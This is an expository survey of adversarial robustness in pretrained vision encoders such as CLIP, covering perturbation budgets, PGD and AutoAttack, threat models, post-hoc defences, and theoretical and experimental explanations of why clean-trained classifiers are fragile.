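# Adversarial robustness of pretrained vision models and the defences added after training

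## Adversarial perturbations, pretrained vision models and defences added after training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In computer vision the input is an image, and the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, each with coauthors, independently showed in 2013 how to compute such changes efficiently.

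Many vision systems now rest on a pretrained encoder (or backbone), a network trained by someone else that turns an image into a vector of numbers called features. The system's builders fit a model for their own task on top of it. Widely used encoders include CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3. Because these encoders already exist and are expensive to train, much of the work on protecting them concerns post-hoc defences, which are added to a model after its training.

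### Perturbations and budgets

A classifier $f$ takes an image $x$, which is a long list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A loss function $L$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

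$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The perturbed image $x+\delta$ must also remain a valid image. The attack succeeds when the model's top class is wrong. The loss is only a proxy for misclassification, and a badly chosen loss can make an attack fail on a model that is easy to fool.

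The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ defines the size of a perturbation $\delta$. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, $\max_i|\delta_i|$, so an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately and allows all of them to change at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, so an ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread thinly over the whole image.

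Image files normally store each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 therefore lets each number change by one step, the smallest change such a file can record. At 4/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124, and at 8/255 anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 values. An ℓ2 budget of 3 on an image of that size allows a change of about 2/255 to every value if spread evenly, or a change to just nine values from one end of the range to the other.

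Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is accuracy on images perturbed by a specified attack within a specified budget, and the figure means little unless both are reported. Tests on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, commonly use a budget of 8/255, tests on the larger photographs of ImageNet often use 4/255, and many tests of CLIP use 1/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) illustrates a complete claim with the example of 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ distortion of 0.031 (about 8/255) against an attacker with full access to the model.

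Measured robust accuracy is also an upper bound on the true value. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that finding the true worst case within the budget is usually intractable, so researchers approximate it with the best attack they have. A stronger attack can only lower the measured accuracy. The paper concedes that norm-bounded perturbations are a poor match for real threats, since a real attacker may crop an image or put a sticker on an object. It still defends their use, arguing that a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too. That is a judgement rather than a theorem, and passing the bounded test does not establish that a model is safe in use.

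### Computing a perturbation

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack for measuring robustness. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Add random noise to the image, staying within the budget.
2. Run the image through the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, that is, how the loss would respond if that value rose slightly.
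3. Keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and move each pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Clip. Any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to the limit, and the attack returns to step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the clipping:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y))\big).$$

The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. If a pixel has an original value of 120, starts at 115 after the noise is added, and has a gradient that stays positive, six steps bring it to 127. The seventh would bring it to 129, but clipping limits it to 128. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full size $\varepsilon$. The ℓ2 version of PGD follows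 the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, and shrinks the whole perturbation when its length exceeds the budget.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Later work showed that PGD can still overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 model whose predictions were so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel. This left PGD with almost no gradient to follow, so the model looked robust. Dividing all its class scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, restored the gradient and gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of its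 robustness.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any one of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One of these keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with a variant of a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{m-s_y}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}},$$

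where $s_y$ is the score of the correct class, $m$ is the best score among the wrong classes, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Rescaling the scores leaves the ratio unchanged, so excessive confidence no longer hides the gradient. The remaining two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradient at all.

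The mixture matters because the attacks can give very different results. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, the cross-entropy version left accuracy at 89.48%, while the version with the new loss reduced it to zero. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, and researchers still use it that way. For example, the experiments in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) apply it to 1,024 images per model.

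### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the model's gradients, which makes it a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, but can usually submit images and read the answers. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. Black-box attackers have two main methods. They can send many queries and use the returned scores or labels to search for a perturbation, or they can compute one on their own substitute model and hope that it works on the target. Public encoders make the substitute method easier, because anyone can download the same CLIP encoder that a private system uses.

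Attacks also differ in whether the attacker knows about the defence. A defence-unaware attack is computed on the undefended model and then tried on the defended one, while an adaptive attack targets the whole defended system. Researchers have sometimes called a test "white-box" when the attacker had every detail of the classifier but did not know about the defence. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-evaluated one such defence, a neural network that removes noise from images before classification. Ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% at 4/255.

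Adaptive testing is hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they chose, although the inventors of almost all of them had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Attackers have two standard techniques for defences that obstruct gradients. If a step has no usable gradient, they substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and if the defence contains randomness, they average the gradient over many runs. But no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence of a novel defence's robustness than it appears.

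### Pretraining and reuse

Pretraining methods differ in where the training signal comes from. Supervised pretraining uses labels assigned by people, such as those that sort ImageNet's 1.28 million training images into 1,000 classes. Self-supervised pretraining uses the images alone. Some self-supervised methods hide part of an image and train the network to fill it in, and others train it to produce matching features for altered copies of the same image. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled self-supervised pretraining to a model with seven billion parameters.

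Image-text pretraining learns from images paired with captions. To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million such pairs and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. In each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity between the features of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones. In their standard forms, all of these pretraining methods minimise an average loss over training images without searching near each image for the perturbation that most increases the loss, so they produce clean-trained models.

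A user can then put the encoder to work in several ways. Zero-shot classification with CLIP needs no training on the task. The user writes each class name $y_i$ into a sentence $p(y_i)$ such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose sentence lies closest to the image. In the notation of *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), the rule is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_i\;\frac{f_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))}{\|f_{\text{img}}(x)\|\,\|f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))\|}.$$

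The fraction is the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two feature vectors, not their lengths. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a constant learned in training and applies a softmax to get probabilities, from which an attacker can compute a loss to maximise. An ordinary image attack leaves the sentences fixed, so the perturbation only has to turn the image's feature vector away from that of the right sentence and towards that of a wrong one.

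A user with labelled examples can fit a linear classifier on frozen features, which is called linear probing. Training changes only a final layer of weights $v$, giving $v^\top g(x)$ for features $g(x)$. This takes little compute because the encoder needs to process each training image only once. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), for instance, saves the features to disk and then fits a logistic regression. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier fitted to the same features.

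Full fine-tuning also updates the encoder. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared it with linear probing on ten benchmarks. On test images resembling the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probing 83%. On images from a different source, fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%. They explain the drop by arguing that fine-tuning changes the features of images like those in the new training set but barely changes the features of others, so the new final layer no longer fits both. Any defence that retrains the encoder on a narrow dataset carries the same risk.

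"Transfer" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Transfer performance is how well a pretrained model does on tasks it was not trained for. Attack transfer is how well a perturbation computed on one model works against another, so defenders want it to be low.

### Adversarial training and post-hoc defences

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over the model's weights $\theta$:

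$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack from the start of this section, which PGD approximates for each batch of images. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Seven steps of PGD add seven forward and backward passes through the network to every weight update, so the method needs much more computation than ordinary training. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 50.0% under seven-step PGD computed on the network itself. Accuracy was 64.2% when they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy was trained only on clean images. Testing only with perturbations from a clean-trained copy would therefore have made the network seem almost immune.

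Post-hoc defences fall into four groups according to what they change.

- Further training changes the stored weights. It usually means adversarial fine-tuning, which is adversarial training that starts from the pretrained model. TeCoA and FARE are two versions for CLIP.
- Input processing leaves the model alone and cleans or scrambles the image before the encoder receives it, for example with a denoiser.
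- Test-time adjustment computes something new for each incoming image with the model's own help. R-TPT tunes the text prompt, CLIPure alters the image's features, and TTC adds a counter-perturbation to the image.
- Smoothing with a certificate classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which allows a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the prediction.

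These categories overlap, since TTC also alters the input. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) instead separates methods that train in advance, methods that tune parameters during inference, and methods that tune no parameters. Input processing, test-time adjustment and smoothing can all be used at test time without changing the stored weights. NIST lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, but not input cleaning or test-time adjustment, as the approaches that have held up against stronger attacks. Each of the three listed approaches reduces accuracy or requires more computation.

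### Kinds of evidence

Theorems can show that a weakness must arise, given assumptions about the data and the training. Controlled experiments can locate a cause by varying one part of training at a time. Researchers attack a released model to measure how badly it fails, and use transfer benchmarks to learn why people still use it. Attacking a defence can show that it fails but can never prove that it is sound. A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a given size will change the model's prediction for a given image. Only reports from systems in use can show whether anyone carries out these attacks outside the laboratory.

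## Mathematical results on why clean training leaves classifiers vulnerable

Some proofs show that no classifier can be both accurate and robust under certain conditions. Others show that a robust classifier exists, but clean training produces a fragile one. Nearly all of these proofs assume simplified data or networks, which limits what they can establish about an encoder such as CLIP.

### Many small changes to a linear score

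A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the products and answers according to the sign of the total, $w^\top x$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that a perturbation $\delta$ changes this total by $w^\top\delta$. To raise the score under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker does best by moving every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

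$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w^\top\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

The sum $\|w\|_1$ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. If there are $d$ pixel values and the weights have average size $m$, the attack moves the score by $\varepsilon m d$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Random noise has a much weaker effect because most of the changes it makes to the score cancel out. If every weight has size $m$ and each pixel value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the typical change in the score is only $\varepsilon m\sqrt d$. For a common CLIP input with 150,528 pixel values, the attack moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size.

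Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their linear classifier told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack with a budget of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. That budget is large, but the digits remain readable.

Under this formula, a linear classifier is fragile when it spreads its weight thinly over many inputs. If it instead puts all its weight on a few reliable inputs, its ℓ1 norm is small compared with its usual score, and a small perturbation budget cannot overturn its answers.

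Extending the argument to deep networks requires assuming that they behave almost linearly near a given image. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they do, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. One such part is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As evidence, they showed that the fast gradient sign method, which is exact for a linear classifier, also made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits.

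*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, and the paper's tests found that an image and its attacked version usually lie on different pieces, and that there are more pieces along the attack direction than along a random one. This contradicts the assumption that one linear piece covers the whole neighbourhood of an image. It is weaker evidence against the idea that small changes add up, since neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes.

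Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks could avoid this weakness. With enough hidden units, a network can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still separates the classes. They noted that ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function.

### A data model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described a task on which the most accurate classifiers must give small weights to many weakly predictive features. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

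Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$. Each one alone predicts the label correctly about 51% of the time. Their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class moves the mean to $-0.03y$ and reduces accuracy to about 0.1%, although each shift is only 6% of the feature's standard deviation of 1.

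This calculation covers one particular classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also proved a bound for all of them. If a classifier has a clean error rate of $e$ and the ℓ∞ budget is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

In the proof, the attacker takes an example whose strong feature is correct and shifts its weak features to the wrong side. It then looks exactly like a clean example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. Such examples make up 5% of the clean data. A classifier with a total error of 1% can misclassify at most a fifth of them, so under attack it answers correctly on at most a fifth of the 95% of examples whose strong feature is correct, or 19% of all examples.

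The bound applies regardless of how the classifier was trained or how much data it had, so within this model any very accurate classifier is vulnerable. A less accurate classifier can avoid this vulnerability. For example, one that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both on clean data and under attack, for any attack budget below 1.

Ordinary training does not produce that classifier. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, when $\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$ and $p\le0.975$. Minimising the clean loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, whereas minimising the adversarial loss gives an accuracy of $p$ on both.

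People recognise images both accurately and robustly, so natural images may not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues replied to this objection that models outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. Researchers have since tested whether real images contain such features by training models on non-robust features alone. In practice, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, as the bound would suggest, but this drop can have other causes.

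### Too few examples

A shortage of data can also make robustness impossible. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose examples form round clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$.

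In this model, a single labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% clean error. Learning a classifier that is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, the error rate of random guessing.

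The proof treats $\theta$ as random and conditions on the training examples. The next positive example then follows a normal distribution centred on some point $\bar z$, and the next negative example follows the same distribution centred on $-\bar z$. An attacker who subtracts $\bar z$ from positive examples and adds it to negative ones makes the two distributions identical, so no classifier can tell them apart. A small training set gives little information about $\theta$, so every coordinate of $\bar z$ is small and the shift fits within the budget.

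With enough examples, however, averaging the labelled training points gives a robust classifier in this model without adversarial training. In the Tsipras model, even unlimited clean data does not help. Large pretraining sets might therefore overcome a shortage of examples but not the obstacle in the Tsipras model.

The size of the data gap also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second data model in which every input value is $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but rounding each value to $+1$ or $-1$, whichever is nearer, removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and a single example is then enough. A similar rounding layer helped on MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or white, but made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training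 images even under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on new images, which is consistent with a shortage of training examples.

### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) connected robustness to model size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measured smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, which is the largest ratio of the change in a model's output to the ℓ2 size of the change in its input. If this constant is small, small perturbations have small effects on the output.

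They made three assumptions. The model belongs to a family with $P$ adjustable parameters of moderate size, and its output varies smoothly with them. The labels contain some noise, with average variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional distributions such as the uniform distribution on a sphere, under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If a model fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions with a mean squared error at least $\gamma$ below the noise level, then with high probability

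$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

Suppose the labels are random, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before looking at the data. Isoperimetry prevents the function from being near $+1$ on a sizeable share of inputs and near $-1$ on another, so its chance of fitting all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $P$ parameters behaves like a collection of roughly $e^P$ functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{P-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/P}$.

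A model with about as many parameters as training examples must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt d$, and keeping the constant from growing with $d$ requires about $nd$ parameters. That many are also enough in principle, because a sum of smooth bumps, one around each training point, fits the data with $n(d+1)$ parameters. So the law makes fragility unavoidable only for models that are too small and fit noisy labels closely. It does not predict whether clean training of a large model will find the smooth solution.

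Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model might need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, compared with $10^8$ to $10^9$ in the robustly trained networks of the time, but they called their reasoning highly speculative. The estimate depends on the effective dimension of the images, which is lower than the number of pixel values because natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. They assumed a dimension about a hundred times smaller than the pixel count. They also cited an estimate of about 40, which with 14 million images would give fewer than $10^9$ parameters, but warned that such estimates may be too low for this purpose.

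The bound also depends heavily on the assumption of isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains a bound of order $\sqrt{n/P}$, with no factor of $d$, so a model needs far fewer parameters before the bound allows it to be smooth. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for arbitrary distributions and recover the same order from the gap between robust training error and robust test error. For 14 million images with 150,528 values each, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.0001, so a bound of this order hardly constrains the model.

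The Lipschitz constant of a score is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying all the scores by ten changes the constant but none of the answers. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced it with the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest input that receives a different answer, which rescaling does not change. Assuming isoperimetry again, they proved that a classifier that fits noisy data with about $n$ parameters has a small average distance, and that a large average distance requires about $nd$ parameters. A larger model is therefore still necessary for robustness, but the result does not show that it is sufficient.

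### Training that misses a robust solution

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied data for which robust networks exist. The inputs form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, and the cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is trained on a standard classification loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

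A robust network for this data, which forms $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, can be built by hand. It has one hidden unit per cluster, which responds only to inputs from that cluster, and changing its answer takes a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of order $\sqrt d$, the same order as the distance between clusters. But if gradient flow fits the training set well enough and each class has a fixed share of the clusters, it provably converges to a network that is accurate on new data but that a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can fool, however many hidden units the network has. The same perturbation, with its sign chosen by class, works on almost every input and on every network that gradient flow could reach, which is one explanation for why attacks transfer between networks.

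A simpler classifier shows where the factor of $k$ comes from. Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and there are 25 centres, each of length 100 and exactly at right angles to the others. A linear classifier can add up the centres of one class, subtract those of the other, and divide by $d$. Its score at each centre is $+1$ or $-1$, and its weight vector has length $\sqrt{25/10{,}000}=0.05$, so a perturbation of length $1/0.05=20$ is enough to bring the score to zero. The hand-built network, which is sensitive to fewer directions at a time, requires a perturbation of length 50.

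The proof shows that the trained network resembles the linear classifier in this respect. Earlier theorems show that gradient flow on such networks approaches a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimisation problem, which is to find the smallest weights that classify every training example with a fixed margin. Under those conditions, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Frei and colleagues showed that every cluster contributes a similar amount overall, which leaves the network sensitive to all $k$ directions at once. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion for perturbations of the training examples themselves.

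Theorists call this tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others its implicit bias, and it depends on details that designers can change. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under ordinary gradient descent on similar data, the hidden units learn averages of the cluster centres. It also proves that clean training leads to a classifier with the best possible order of robustness when the two class labels are replaced with a separate label for each cluster.

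In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) kept the two labels but raised each ReLU's output to a power and rescaled the weights to match. They proved that a network is robust if each of its units is aligned with a single cluster. They also conjectured that training the modified network produces this alignment, and their experiments supported the conjecture.

These results show that clean training does not always produce fragile classifiers, but it does not guarantee robust ones either, even when the network is large and robust networks exist. Li and colleagues' theorem on finer labels does not cover captions or CLIP's way of training, so it does not establish that the extra detail in captions, compared with class names, makes CLIP more robust.

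### Features in superposition

An account from 2025 locates the weakness in how networks store information. Here a feature means a concept, such as fur or a wheel, that a network represents as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Reading off one feature then picks up some of the others. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, of unit length, and strength $a_i$, the reading for feature $j$ is

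$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,v_i^\top v_j .$$

Interference is the total effect that other active features have on a feature's reading because they overlap with it. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so interference stays small and the network can learn thresholds that suppress it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that this protection fails against inputs chosen to make the interference large. If 100 features each overlap with a target by 0.1, activating each by 0.05 changes the target's reading by 0.5. Many small effects again add up, now across internal features as well as pixels.

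In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) analysed a small linear network that compresses its input into a few dimensions before choosing a class. They proved that the ℓ2 perturbation of a given length that most raises the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ points along $W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$, where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. This follows directly because the difference between the two scores is linear in the input, so it increases fastest along its gradient.

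The perturbations PGD found closely matched this direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all its classes at right angles, none of 1,000 attacks changed its prediction without changing the true class. The rate at which attacks transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data led the networks towards the same arrangement of directions.

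The evidence from image classifiers is less decisive. Stevinson and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final classifier, and tested how well overlap between the class directions predicted each attack's effect on the uninvolved classes. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. Both figures are averages over successful attacks, so attacks still worked in the ten-dimensional layer, where overlap explained little about them. Overlap in earlier layers or other causes could account for some of these successes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

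### Classifiers built on a frozen encoder

None of these results deals with the usual way of reusing a pretrained model, in which a user fits a linear classifier to fixed features. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a bound for this case that makes no assumption about how the encoder was trained. Let $g(x)$ be the encoder's features and let $W_i$ be the final layer's weights for class $i$. For the cross-entropy loss and any fixed set of images,

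$$\text{average rise in loss under attack}\;\le\;2\,\max_i\|W_i\|_2\times\text{average of }\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

The last factor measures how far an attacker can move the encoder's features. The proof bounds how fast the loss can change with the class scores, then uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the weights from the movement of the features.

A companion result covers single predictions. Let $s_j$ be the score of class $j$ on the unaltered image. Class $j$ cannot overtake the current answer $y$ if no allowed perturbation moves the features as far as

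$$\frac{s_y-s_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2},$$

and the answer is safe if this holds for every other class. The same reasoning applies to zero-shot classification with CLIP, with the sentence vectors in place of the weights. Suppose the unit-length vectors for "dog" and "wolf" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, which puts them 0.447 apart, and an image is closer to "dog" by 0.05 in cosine similarity. Then "wolf" cannot overtake "dog" unless the image's unit-length feature vector moves by at least $0.05/0.447\approx0.11$.

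Both results give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for robustness. A classifier is guaranteed to be robust if its encoder is stable and its margins are large enough. A classifier with an unstable encoder may still be robust, because the features may move in directions that the final layer ignores. Nern and colleagues state that robustness is undecided when the condition fails.

The bound on the loss is also loose. In a test with an adversarially trained encoder, pretrained on ImageNet and used in a classifier for CIFAR-10, the rise in loss was 1.11 and the bound was 15.7, after both were divided by the factor for the weights. The bound gives a good reason to protect the encoder, but it cannot show that every classifier built on a clean-trained encoder will fail.

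### From the theorems to real encoders

The case that vulnerability is unavoidable is weak for ordinary photographs and small perturbation budgets. Schmidt and colleagues discuss a theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi that limits the robustness of every possible classifier, given assumptions about how the images are generated. They object that the limit applies equally to human vision, although people easily recognise many images that fool current models. Min and Vidal cite a proof that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate in a small part of the input space, which natural images plausibly do. Nern and colleagues cite a proof that one does exist when the separation between classes meets certain conditions.

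A general limit can also be too loose to matter. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, proved a ceiling on the sum of capability and robustness, both measured as amounts of information, for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. For OpenVLA, one such model, the sum is about 1,000 nats below the ceiling (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while its capability is less than ten nats. The ceiling therefore leaves room for a model that is much better in both respects.

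The proofs about training apply to systems unlike the encoders in use. Frei and colleagues assume a network with one hidden layer and data with two classes and nearly perpendicular clusters. CLIP and DINOv2 have many layers, and neither was trained on class labels. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) describes the robustness of clean-trained models as largely unexplored, even for networks simplified enough to analyse with the neural tangent kernel, a standard mathematical approximation of training. None of these theorems proves that the way CLIP or DINOv2 was trained makes it vulnerable.

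Part of the argument holds without the simplifications. Two classifiers can agree on every clean image and differ greatly on nearby images, as the hand-built and trained networks of Frei and colleagues nearly do. A loss computed only on clean images does not distinguish between two such classifiers, so if training favours the robust one, the reason must be the architecture, the data or the training method.

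## Controlled experiments on where the vulnerability comes from

Researchers can separate the effects of the data, the architecture and the training method by changing one at a time. The best-known experiments changed the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that ordinary images contain faint patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy learns these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attack exploits them.

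### Robust and non-robust features

In this work, a feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label, so that for some $\rho>0$

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho .$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation within the budget, so that for some $\gamma>0$

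$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature, such as the average of the many weak features in the Tsipras model, meets the first condition but not the second. Minimising a clean loss favours useful features, whether or not they are robust.

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image $x$, they started from an unrelated image and altered it by gradient descent until an adversarially trained network gave it almost the same last-layer features as $x$. They gave the result the label of $x$. A network trained on these altered images, without adversarial examples, was accurate on the original test set and fairly robust. When they repeated the procedure using a network trained only on clean images in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network was accurate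 but had almost no robustness.

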